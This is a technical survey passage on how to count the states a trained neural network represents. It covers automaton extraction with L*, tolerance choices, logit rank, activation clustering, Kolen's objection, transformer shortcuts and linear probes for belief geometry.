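A network that classifies strings can answer a membership query directly, but an equivalence query covers infinitely many strings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximated equivalence queries by building a second, rougher automaton to compare with the one from L*. They started with the whole space of activation vectors as one region, split it as needed, and treated each region as a state. When the two automata disagreed about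 a string, they ran the network on it. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string became a counterexample; otherwise, they split one of the rough automaton's regions.

The method uses activations only to decide which strings to test. The L* automaton separates two states only when the network's answers differ, so the number of states is a lower bound on the number of classes the network distinguishes.

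For each of the seven Tomita grammars, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton from a trained network in under two seconds. They also trained nine networks on random ten-state automata with three input symbols, using three sizes of network:

| Units per layer | States found in each of three networks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11, 11, 155 |
| 100 | 11, 10, 11 |
| 500 | 10, 10, 10 |

By the lower-bound argument, that network really did distinguish at least 155 classes of history, so the 155 states are not an extraction error. The network had still classified at least 99.9% of held-out strings correctly, which shows that a network can have far more states than its task with almost no effect on accuracy. Extraction can also find too few states. In one experiment with another type of recurrent network, the equivalence check accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

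When no finite automaton can do the task, the number of states counted depends on when the search stops. For example, a machine that checks whether parentheses balance must track how many are open, and that number has no limit. On two networks trained for this task, each counterexample led L* to add one more level of nesting, and the search reached eight levels within its 400-second limit. When the search used random strings instead of the rough automaton to find counterexamples, it reached only two levels on one network and three on the other.

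The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though that network had classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, scored perfectly on its training and test sets but accepted "25.net". L* had proposed a 134-state automaton for this network when time ran out, and that automaton did little better than chance on the training strings.

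Later work has extended the method to transformers and removed the need for activations. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) answer equivalence queries by sampling inputs at random. On the i-th query they test

n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

inputs and accept the automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. The chance of ever accepting an automaton that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs is then at most δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 369 inputs and the tenth takes 993. This guarantee concerns inputs drawn from the sampling distribution, so the method can still miss differences that appear only on rare inputs, as random sampling did with deeply nested parentheses.

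Da Silva and Yovine's automata read trees, which suit nested languages such as balanced parentheses. From one transformer trained on such a language, they extracted an automaton with two states when the procedure rejected all ill-formed inputs without running the network, and one with 53 states when it ran the network on unbalanced strings as well. The two automata agreed on every well-formed input in a sample. However, some of the 53 states may come from the procedure itself. With an artificial target that accepts every string, the second version of the procedure gave 21 states, because it still rejected certain trees automatically and the automaton had to distinguish those trees from the rest.

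### Replacing the significance test with a tolerance

A language model suits state-splitting methods such as CSSR because it returns probabilities directly, so we don't have to estimate them from counts. For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, distinguishing a run of five ones from a run of six took about 27,000 observations of each. With a network, it takes one query for each, however rare the history. CSSR also required guessing where its longest endings lead, whereas with a network we can extend any history and query again.

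Random errors in the training data still become fixed errors in the network's predictions, though, and repeating a query can't average them out. A trained network will almost never give exactly the same probabilities for two histories that belong to the same true state. A significance test would make every history its own state, because without sampling noise every difference is significant. The analyst has to choose a tolerance instead. If each of the network's probabilities can be wrong by as much as e, the tolerance must be at least 2e to keep equivalent histories together. True states whose predictions are closer than that may then merge.

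The Simple Nonunifilar Source shows how much the tolerance matters. After n ones, the chance of a 0 is n/(2(n + 1)), which runs through 0, 0.25, 0.333, 0.375, 0.4 and so on towards 0.5. A perfect network would return these values. To minimize the number of groups, we can start from the smallest value and begin a new group whenever the next value differs from the first in the group by more than the tolerance. This gives:

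- **Tolerance 0.1:** four groups, for 0, 1–2, 3–19, and 20 or more ones.
- **Tolerance 0.05:** five groups, for 0, 1, 2–3, 4–9, and 10 or more ones.
- **Tolerance 0.01:** thirteen groups. Runs of zero to five ones each have their own group, followed by 6–7, 8–9, 10–13, 14–20, 21–38, 39–199, and 200 or more.

Longer continuations would not separate the histories any further. After another 1, two predictions move closer together, and after a 0 they are identical.

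These groups are not the states of a unifilar model, because the current group and the next symbol don't always determine the next group. At a tolerance of 0.05, adding a 1 to a run of two ones gives a run of three, which is in the same group, but adding a 1 to a run of three gives a run of four, which is in the next group. In a unifilar model, if runs of n and n + d ones share a state, then so must runs of n + 2d, n + 3d and so on, whose predictions approach 0.5. The prediction after n ones must therefore be within the tolerance t of 0.5. Each run too short to meet this condition needs its own state, so the smallest unifilar model has 1/(2t) states.

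A looser rule merges any two histories that a chain of others connects, provided each step in the chain is within the tolerance. The same source then has far fewer states:

| Tolerance | Chains allowed | All pairs within tolerance | All pairs within tolerance, unifilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 13 | 50 |

With chains and a tolerance of 0.1, one state contains predictions from 0.25 to almost 0.5, so a stated tolerance is hard to interpret without the rule for applying it. The order of the steps also changes the number of states. If we start from the groups in the middle column and split them until the model is unifilar, we get 21, 11 and 201 states instead of 5, 10 and 50, and the loosest tolerance gives more states than the middle one.

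### Extracting automata from probabilities

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to compare probabilities within a tolerance. Each cell of their table holds the network's probability for the last token of a continuation, given the history and the rest of the continuation. Using the probability of the whole continuation would be a mistake, because long continuations all have probabilities near zero, and these would be within any tolerance of one another.

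Two histories match if all corresponding cells in their rows differ by at most the tolerance. The algorithm groups matching histories, splits the groups to make them unifilar, splits them again so that all pairs match, and then makes them unifilar again. Weiss and colleagues answered equivalence queries by comparing the automaton with the network on up to 500 sampled sequences.

They recovered the correct state graphs from networks trained on the Tomita grammars and on three automata with nine, five and four states. All of these graphs have states with clearly different predictions. They trained their other networks on data from a public competition, which included artificial data, natural language, software and biological sequences. On one artificial language with 20 symbols, a tolerance of 0.1 produced a model with one state, whose most likely next token differed from the network's in 38%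 of cases. A tolerance of 0.05 produced 152 states and reduced the disagreement to 9%. They also removed two thresholds that had excluded improbable tokens in the first run, so the tolerance may not explain the whole change.

For seven of the ten competition languages, the algorithm returned between 4,987 and 5,000 states. The table could hold at most 5,000 histories, so almost every history had become its own state and the count reflected that limit. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the algorithm finishes too quickly. This is reasonable for someone who wants a good approximation, but it lets the analyst's expectations influence the number of states.

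The tolerance also has to suit the size of the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, most tokens have probabilities far below 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.1 would hide almost all differences except those in the few most likely tokens. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 would count as equal, although the first is a thousand times the second.

### Testing a network against a known automaton

An analyst who knows the true automaton can check whether a network draws the right distinctions without first extracting the network's states. Vafa and colleagues do this with two tests, in which a continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

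The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state. It samples 30 continuations that the network allows after the first history and checks whether the network also allows them after the second. A single failure gives the pair a score of zero. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and compares the shortest continuations that separate them in the automaton with those that separate them in the network. Recall is the share of the automaton's separating continuations that also separate the histories in the network. Precision is the share of the network's separating continuations that also separate them in the automaton.

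The table gives average scores for transformers trained on taxi routes and on Othello games. The "noisy" routes are shortest paths after random changes to street lengths.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
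| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Standard checks had given little warning of these failures. The taxi networks had a high rate of legal turns, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases. Checking only the next token would also have missed the problem, since it gives the random-walk network a compression score of 100%, compared with 50% when full continuations are checked.

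The compression test is strict. If the 30 continuations contained 1,500 turns in total, for example, wrongly forbidding one turn in 2,000 would fail about half of all pairs. But if such scattered errors caused the failures, scores would depend heavily on the number of continuations, and Vafa and colleagues found that scores changed little with that number. The failures therefore seem to be concentrated in particular states. Maps that the researchers reconstructed from the routes also support this. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one than the network's routes did.

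The scores also predicted how the Othello networks would behave. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with a random legal move, the network trained on synthetic games still completed 97% of games legally, but the one trained on championship games completed only 5%. In a separate experiment, they gave large language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression, because it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible after two equivalent sets of clues. The researchers could not obtain token probabilities and had to ask for verdicts in words, so errors in reasoning about a statement could also lower the score.

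Both tests need the true automaton to identify which pairs of histories should match and which continuations should separate the others. Vafa and colleagues call this restriction to known finite automata their main limitation. The tests can show that a network splits or merges states, but they can't count the states of an unknown process.

### The rank of log-probabilities

For a model of natural language, grouping histories soon produces nearly as many states as histories, so one can ask how many dimensions its predictions need instead. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study this with what they call the extended logit matrix. It has a row for each history h and a column for each combination of a future f and a token z. The entry is the log-probability of z after h and f, minus the average log-probability of all tokens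 at that point:

log P(z | h, f) − average over z′ of log P(z′ | h, f)

A row with all possible futures contains everything needed to continue that history. The logit rank is the rank of the whole matrix, which includes more than the next-token scores (the entries where f is empty). The rank of the next-token scores alone can't exceed the width of the network's final layer, because that layer computes them as a linear function of its input. An analyst who used only those scores could therefore end up measuring the layer's width instead of the number of hidden states.

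Logit rank is like Hankel rank, but it uses the logarithms of conditional probabilities instead of the joint probabilities of histories and futures. When the Hankel rank is low, one can predict by adding up probabilities. A low logit rank means that one can predict from a short state vector. Each token updates this vector linearly, as in a generalized HMM, but an exponential function turns the result into probabilities. Golowich and colleagues prove that having such a state vector is equivalent to having low logit rank, provided the update may also depend on the position in the sequence.

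Neither rank limits the other. The Simple Nonunifilar Source has Hankel rank 2, but its logit rank is infinite. After n ones and then k more, the log of the odds of a 0 is

log((n + k)/(n + k + 2))

For large n + k, this is close to −2/(n + k). If a matrix has finite rank and each entry depends only on n + k, its entries can approach zero only exponentially. These values shrink much more slowly, so their matrix has infinite rank. The opposite case occurs in a binary process where the log-odds of a 1 are −0.1 times the surplus of ones over zeros so far. The surplus after a history and a future is the sum of their separate surpluses, so the logit rank is 2, but the Hankel rank is infinite.

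Logarithms also give more weight to improbable tokens. If a token is impossible, its log-probability is minus infinity. A trained network normally gives it a tiny probability instead, and changing that probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² barely affects the predictions but changes the matrix a lot.

To estimate the rank for real language models, Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 histories (50 to 200 characters long) and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia. A matrix covering every token would have had about 10¹³ entries, so for each future they kept only the 50 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability after seeing that future alone. They then computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each successive dimension contributes. The number of singular values above zero is the matrix's rank.

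For OLMo-7b, an open language model with seven billion parameters, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−0.536. Most of the other trained models that Golowich and colleagues tested had exponents slightly above 1/2. A matrix of independent random numbers would have singular values of nearly equal size, and an untrained model had an exponent of about 0.374, so training produces some of this structure. The researchers also generated plausible continuations of a prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated prompts, which shows that the linear relations between histories hold well enough to be useful.

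### A spectrum with no natural cut-off

If a network had learned a process of rank 5 with small errors, its singular values would drop sharply after the fifth, and an analyst could read off the rank. A power law has no such drop. With an exponent of 0.536, the eleventh value is 95% of the tenth, and the 101st is more than 99% of the hundredth. The analyst therefore has to choose a cut-off, usually the share of the matrix's total squared size that the chosen dimensions must account for. The table shows how many dimensions are needed if 10,000 singular values follow this law exactly. It excludes the largest singular value, as Golowich and colleagues did when they fitted the exponent.

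| Share accounted for | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32 |
| 75% | about 420 |
| 90% | about 2,600 |
| 99% | about 8,700 |

Golowich and colleagues emphasize that an exponent of 1/2 is a threshold. The squared error from keeping r dimensions is the sum of the squares of the singular values after the rth. With an exponent above 1/2, that sum stays bounded as the matrix grows, so a fixed number of dimensions achieves any given relative accuracy. Below 1/2, the number of dimensions must grow in proportion to the matrix.

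With an exponent of 0.536, however, the number of dimensions needed for a 90% share would level off only at around 40 trillion. Under the same law, a matrix with 100,000 singular values would need about 16,000, so in practice the count would keep rising with the number of histories sampled. The exponent is also close to the threshold, and Golowich and colleagues report that it tends to fall slightly as the matrix gets larger.

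The same researchers measured the error in the log-probabilities directly in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025). For a model with one billion parameters, the average error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, for ranks from 5 to 500. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in rank reduces the error by only 37%, and halving the error requires about a thousandfold increase. The paper proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model of approximately low logit rank by querying its log-probabilities, but the proof requires the error to fall much faster than the measured rate. When the researchers ran a simplified version of the algorithm on an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they used a rank of 4,000 to generate readable text.

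## Building a state graph by clustering activations

Counting states from predictions leaves open where in the network those states sit, if they sit anywhere. To find out, researchers group the activation vectors themselves. The idea suits recurrent networks, because the vector after t symbols depends only on the previous vector and the new symbol:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

An automaton updates its state in the same way. If the vectors form tight groups, and each input symbol moves every vector in a group to the same next group, then the groups behave exactly like an automaton's states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) uses the term "clustering hypothesis" for the expectation that training produces such groups.

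### The procedure

C. Lee Giles and colleagues proposed the basic method in the early 1990s, and most later versions follow the same steps:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the activation vector after every symbol.
2. Partition the vectors into regions. Treat each region as a provisional state and label it with the network's output there.
3. For each region and symbol, look up where the symbol takes the region's vectors. If they land in several regions, keep the most common destination or split the region.
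4. Minimize the automaton by merging states that no future input could tell apart.

Suppose a network reports whether it has read an even or an odd number of ones, and the second step gives four regions:

| Region | Output | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | even | P | Q |
| Q | odd | R | P |
| R | odd | Q | S |
| S | even | S | R |

Minimization first groups the regions that have the same output, P with S and Q with R. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol. Here a 0 keeps every region in its group and a 1 moves every region to the other group, so neither group splits and two states remain.

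Both numbers are correct. The analyst distinguished four regions in the activations, but they form only two classes when grouped by the automaton's behavior, and L* could have found those two without looking at the activations. Minimization also relies on clear-cut outputs such as "even" and "odd". Next-token probabilities would again require a tolerance.

### Choosing the partition

The earliest versions divided the activation space into a grid. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which each unit's range is split at 0.5, so the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls in the cell (1, 0, 0). The number of possible cells doubles with each unit, so 100 units give about 10³⁰. Most cells stay empty, but a boundary can still cut through a tight group of activation vectors and turn one state into two.

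Clustering with k-means scales better. It places K centers so that the vectors lie as close as possible to their nearest center, but someone has to choose K. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) raises K until the automaton agrees with the network on more than 99% of strings. This rule can miss most of a network's states. Weiss and colleagues found at least 155 states in one network, but the correct ten-state automaton would agree with that network on 99.9% of strings, so the search could stop at ten.

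Wang and colleagues tried every number of clusters K from 3 to 15 on ten networks for each of the seven Tomita grammars. Depending on the grammar, between 50% and 100% of the 130 automata classified every test string correctly, and the average was 75%. Below K = 8, accuracy was poor and variable for most grammars. When K is too small, a cluster can combine two states that have different successors, so a deterministic network appears to move at random. A larger K did less harm because minimization removed the surplus states. But small values of K don't explain all the failures. Half of the extractions for the third grammar failed, even though only two of the thirteen values of K were below the five states it needs.

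The number of clusters is even harder to choose on real language data. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extracted automata that rewrite words, for example to add a grammatical ending. They used at least 50 clusters and tuned the number for accuracy on held-out words. When a symbol led from one cluster to several others, they trained a classifier to split the cluster. Their Cebuano transducer had 280 states, while one that experts wrote by hand had 30. Both were right on 86.5% of test words. Minimization had already merged equivalent states, so the 280 states are not duplicates, but test accuracy does not favor either number.

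### Letting the network choose its own codes

A quantized bottleneck avoids setting the number of clusters directly. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) trained a small network to compress each activation vector into a code whose units are each −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the vector from that code. They then inserted this bottleneck into the original network, so that the original network's memory passed through the code at each step, and trained the combined network further if its performance had dropped. Each distinct code that occurs when the combined network runs is a provisional state.

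The analyst chooses the number of units in the code, but this sets only a very high limit on the number of distinct codes. Eight units allow 6,561 codes and 64 allow about 3 × 10³⁰. The table gives some results for the Tomita grammars.

| Grammar | True states | Units in the code | Accuracy | Codes in use | After minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 100% | 13 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 100% | 28 | 2 |
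| 5 | 4 | 8 | 96% | 192 | 115 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 100% | 316 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 98% | 100 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 16 | 99% | 518 | 11 |

When the network with the bottleneck is perfectly accurate, the number of codes varies, but minimization recovers the true number of states. Minimization preserves the network's behavior, including its mistakes, so even a few errors can make the count wrong. At 96% accuracy, the fifth grammar appears to need 115 states. An analyst should check that the discretized network is accurate before interpreting its states.

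Koul and colleagues also applied the method to networks that play Atari games. For Pong, between 373 and 383 codes shrank to three or four states. In the three-state machine, the observation alone determined the next state, so the network seemed to react to the screen without using memory.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) examined the machines before minimization and described them very differently. One of their Pong machines had 383 states in a sequence with no branches, so it could play a perfect game by following a fixed list of actions and ignoring the screen. Its minimized version had three states and 12 kinds of observation. Because the game was deterministic, a fixed list of actions and a set of reactions to the screen could produce the same play.

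The small count is partly due to missing data. A table for 383 states and 369 observations has about 141,000 cells, and a game that always unfolds in the same way fills few of them. The minimization method can merge two states if no filled cell contradicts the merger, so the final number of states depends on which cells are filled. For Space Invaders, Danesh and colleagues obtained 30 states with one pair of bottleneck sizes and 11 with another, with identical scores.

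### Merging states one pair at a time

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with a tree that has one state for each prefix of the sampled strings. They merge two states if the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both, and if the cosine similarity of their activation vectors exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a tolerance. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Merging can create loops, which let the automaton handle strings outside the sample. A final minimization removes any duplicate states.

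This method recovered faithful automata for all seven Tomita grammars. It doesn't require the user to set the number of states in advance, but the user must choose κ instead. The order in which states are merged can also affect the result, because a merged state keeps the vector of only one of its members.

Merrill and Tsilivis derive a safe κ for one kind of network. Suppose each of its d units is nearly saturated, meaning close to one of two extreme values. After scaling all vectors to length 1, let ε be the largest distance between a vector and its fully saturated version. Two vectors then represent the same saturated state if their cosine similarity is at least 1 − κ, where

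κ < 2(1/√d − ε)²

With 100 units, κ can be almost 0.02 if saturation is perfect, but must be below 0.005 if ε is 0.05. If ε is 0.1 or more, no value of κ is safe. The tolerance therefore follows from a measurable property of the network, which is rare among methods for counting states. However, the experiments used a very small κ and relied on minimization to merge equivalent states.

Slimi and colleagues extended the method to sequences of real numbers. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on every test, but the researchers first had to divide the possible inputs into classes, such as negative and nonnegative numbers. The analyst therefore has to choose how to group the inputs instead of how to group the activations.

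### How states merge during training

Merrill and Tsilivis noticed that extraction became easier when they kept training a network after it classified everything correctly, because its activation vectors became more compressed. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) followed this process from the start on the streaming parity task, which asks whether the number of ones so far is even or odd.

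The researchers trained a network with one recurrent layer of 100 units on all binary strings of up to ten symbols. At each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton by treating two activation vectors as one state if the distance between them was below 1% of the vectors' standard deviation. The automaton began with a few states and random outputs, then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorizing the data. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite and the network suddenly became accurate at all tested lengths, up to 10,000 symbols.

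Their explanation rests on continuity. Suppose the network is right about one history and wrong about a nearby one that should have the same output. Moving the second vector toward the first then reduces the error. In a simplified model of two nearby vectors, the squared distance between them ends at

A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B is zero only if the two histories have the same correct output after every continuation in the training data. If B is zero and A is negative, the final distance is zero. A equals the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations, so histories merge only with enough data and small initial weights. The model predicts that long histories merge more easily than short ones, and the experiment confirmed this.

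All 103,460 pairs that merged in the trained network agreed on every future output. If that figure covers all the training strings, about a million pairs could have merged, and only about a tenth did. The final automaton had many more states than the two the task requires, until minimization reduced it to two. A high state count before minimization is therefore not evidence that a network has failed to learn the process.

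The average distance between vectors grew throughout training, so the mergers were not an artifact of applying a fixed cutoff to vectors that were all drawing closer together. Tasks based on random automata with one to seven states gave similar results.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1994) argued in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can return a finite automaton even when the network doesn't implement one. Two histories should share a state only if the same future inputs always produce the same outputs after both, but clustering groups histories by how close their activation vectors are. If the network pulls nearby vectors apart as it processes more input, histories in the same cluster may later produce different outputs.

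One of Kolen's examples is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Two starting points 0.001 apart are about half the range apart after nine steps. If the starting point is random and we record only which half of the range the number is in, the record is indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, which have one causal state. If we record thirds instead, as he does, the same rule gives three states. The first third leads to the first or second, the second to the third or first, and the third to the second or third. A finer partition doesn't make the transitions deterministic, because the rule stretches every region to twice its width.

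He also showed this behavior in a recurrent network with three units. He started 1,000 copies of the network within 0.01 of one another. After 17 steps, the copies no longer all gave the same output, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region the network can occupy.

The partition can matter even when the network is a perfect predictor. Consider a network trained on the Simple Nonunifilar Source that stores the belief in generator state A, which is 1/(n + 1) after n ones, as a single number. We can divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal cells and follow the procedure, keeping the most common destination for each symbol:

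| Cells in the grid | Cells in use | States reachable after step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 20 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 36 |

The majority rule makes states disappear in the last column. With ten cells, runs of three and four ones share a cell. Another 1 usually leaves the run in that cell, so the rule deletes the transition to longer runs. None of these counts is a property of the network, which distinguishes infinitely many histories.

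Wang and colleagues present their experiments as an answer to Kolen because they trained networks from ten random initial activation vectors per grammar and could still extract correct automata. This shows that training copes with different starting points, but Kolen's concern was whether a trained network pulls nearby vectors apart as it reads. Some of their other results support him. After 70 rounds of training on the fourth grammar, one network correctly classified all test strings of up to 15 symbols but fewer than 1% of those with 200 symbols. The automaton extracted from it classified all of them correctly. Because the automaton was more accurate than the network on long strings, it poorly describes what the network does with them.

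A stronger reply is that some networks pull nearby vectors together. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, built networks by hand with roughly one unit per automaton state. Leaving aside the other units' influence, a unit with value x takes the next value

1 / (1 + e^{H(1 − 2x)/2})

where H is the strength of the weights. If H is 4 or less, repeating this step brings every value to 0.5, so the network forgets its state. At H = 6, values settle near 0.07 or 0.93, and each step removes about 60% of any small error. Omlin and Giles encoded a random 100-state automaton in this way. With H above 6.3, the network made no mistakes on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. They also observed that the states of trained networks often deteriorate on long strings, so their proof shows that stable states are possible but doesn't establish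 that training produces them.

Ginn and colleagues cite a 1996 proof by Mike Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns a finite automaton's language must organize its activations to match the automaton. The proof applies only to languages that a finite automaton can process. Recurrent networks can also learn other languages, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, and for those a finite state graph is always an approximation.

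Kolen's objection is therefore strongest for processes with infinitely many beliefs and for networks that are accurate only on short strings. An analyst can check for the second problem by slightly changing an activation vector, running the network on the same symbols from the original and changed vectors, and measuring whether the gap between the resulting activations shrinks. Kolen accepted extraction as a way to design automata, because the network's dynamics no longer matter once the designer discards the network.

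### Grouping activations by what they predict

Clustering by distance can also fail to separate the states when another feature of the activations varies more. Suppose one coordinate is −1 or 1 depending on the state, while another records the position in the sequence on a scale from 0 to 10. With two clusters, k-means would separate early positions from late ones. That split reduces the within-cluster variance from 9.3 to 3.1, whereas separating the two states reduces it only to 8.3.

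Grouping vectors by the futures they predict avoids this problem and follows the definition of a causal state more closely. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici took a step in this direction in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, with an algorithm that builds a state machine from a network's functional behavior, without regard to its wiring or weights. In 2019, Amy Zhang and colleagues proposed learning causal-state representations for agents that see only part of their environment. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation from past observations and actions, then compressed its activation vectors into discrete states that preserve the predictions. The method needs a network that predicts well and a limit on how finely to divide the vectors. They tested it on navigation tasks, from grid worlds to games with images, by checking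 whether agents could learn good policies from the resulting states. Success shows that the states are useful, but not that their number is right, because an agent can do well with too many states or with some merged.

Nicolas Brodu and James Crutchfield's kernel ε-machines extend causal states to continuous data, where no two histories are ever identical. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two histories or two futures are. To estimate what follows a history x, the method gives each recorded history a weight:

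w(x) = (G + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

G holds the similarities between all pairs of recorded histories, k(x) holds the similarities between x and each recorded history, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that limits the effect of noise. Applying the weights to the recorded futures gives an estimate of the distribution of futures after x, which identifies the causal state. The method then places these estimates in a low-dimensional space.

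Brodu and Crutchfield tested this method on HMMs with finitely many causal states, HMMs with uncountably many, and noisy chaotic systems. An analyst could use activation vectors as the histories, but would have to choose the two kernels, the value of λ, and the length of the futures. With 10,000 vectors, G has 100 million entries. The method outputs a map of the causal states, and the analyst would still need to choose a tolerance to get a count from it.

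### Why transformers are different

The procedure for recurrent networks assumes that the current activation vector and the next symbol determine the next vector. In a transformer, the next vector also depends on earlier positions, so two histories may give the same vector at the final layer but different vectors after the same next symbol. A conflicting transition is therefore evidence of a bad partition in a recurrent network but may be normal in a transformer.

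To compute parity, a transformer can use attention to average all the symbols so far, multiply by the length to get the number of ones, and then check whether that number is even. This method doesn't update a parity bit from one position to the next. For strings of up to 50 symbols, an analyst would find 51 groups in a layer that holds the number of ones, but only two in a layer that holds the answer.

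Similar shortcuts exist for every finite automaton. Each symbol acts as a function that takes each state to its successor, and a string acts as the composition of these functions. Because the compositions can be grouped in any way, a network can combine neighboring symbols in its first layer, neighboring pairs in its second, and so on. Ten layers cover 1,024 symbols, which a recurrent network would read in 1,024 steps. The intermediate vectors describe what a block of symbols does to any state, so they are not states themselves. If the automaton tracks the order of five objects, for example, a block can have any of 120 effects.

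Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that transformers can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input length, and that many automata need only a fixed number of layers. They found that trained transformers also learn such shallow shortcuts, but these can fail on inputs unlike the training data.

Language models that track the order of shuffled objects appear to work similarly. In 2025, Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas studied models that they had trained or fine-tuned to report the order after a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. Some combined the effects of neighboring blocks, as in the construction above. Others first computed whether the total rearrangement was odd or even, which ruled out some of the possible answers, and then combined blocks to find the right one. The first group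 tended to generalize better.

van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging states in a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96. They found no clear merging in its activation vectors, although its attention patterns first split and then merged, much as the states of their recurrent network had. Even this result depended on the tolerance, which they set at 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. Much larger or smaller values gave either a single state or the maximum number throughout.

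One can still draw a state graph for a transformer by grouping histories by their vectors at a chosen layer, adding a symbol to each history, running the network again on the longer string and recording the new group. The arrows in this graph link one group of histories to another, but the network need not contain any step that turns the shorter history's vector into the longer one's. Ginn and colleagues say that attempts to extract automata from transformers have had mixed success.

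## Measuring belief geometry in activations

Clustering is meant to find separate groups of activation vectors, but a network that tracks uncertainty may not produce any. If a network represents the fractal of beliefs for the three-state Mess3 process, k-means will divide the fractal into however many patches the analyst specifies, and none of them will be a generator state.

The shape of the cloud of points is more informative. A belief over the hidden states of Mess3 has three entries that sum to one, so a network that stores these beliefs linearly should spread them over a flat two-dimensional region. If nothing else varied in the network's activations, adding one to that dimension would give the Hankel rank of 3.

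The corners of the region where beliefs lie give information that its dimension doesn't. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one generator state. In their 2026 work on factored representations, Shai and colleagues compare this with two independent copies of the Simple Nonunifilar Source, which have four joint states. If a network stores a separate belief about each copy, its cloud lies in a square, which has two dimensions like the triangle but four corners. Similarly, separate beliefs about five three-state HMMs span ten dimensions, in a region with 3⁵ = 243 corners. The Bloch Walk has no finite HMM, and its disc of states has no corners. Researchers have used this idea to look for simplexes, which generalize the triangle to higher dimensions, in the language model Gemma-2-9B.

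In Mess3, an analyst can argue that three corners are enough but can't say where they are. The belief in a state never exceeds 0.989, even after an endless run of the matching token, so the cloud of beliefs stops short of the triangle's corners. A slightly larger triangle would describe the same process.

### Fitting activations to known beliefs

In 2024, Shai and colleagues tested whether the predicted fractal is really there. Their transformer had four layers with one attention head each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, and it read up to ten tokens. The procedure has four steps:

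1. Train the network to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences.
2. Run it on every possible input and record the residual stream at each position. With three tokens, there are 88,572 sequences of one to ten tokens.
3. Use the matrices of the true HMM to calculate the belief b after each sequence.
4. Find the matrix W and the vector c that minimize the sum of ‖b − (Wa + c)‖² over all sequences, where a is the activation vector.

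Plotting Wa + c for every sequence closely reproduced the fractal. At the last layer, the mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability.

A linear map from 64 dimensions has many free parameters and could fit a spurious pattern, so Shai and colleagues checked the fit in three ways. They repeated it at several stages of training, and the fractal emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved. They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and found a similar error on the other 80%. They also randomly shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The fitted map then sent every point to the center of the triangle, so the regression can't produce a fractal from activations that don't contain one.

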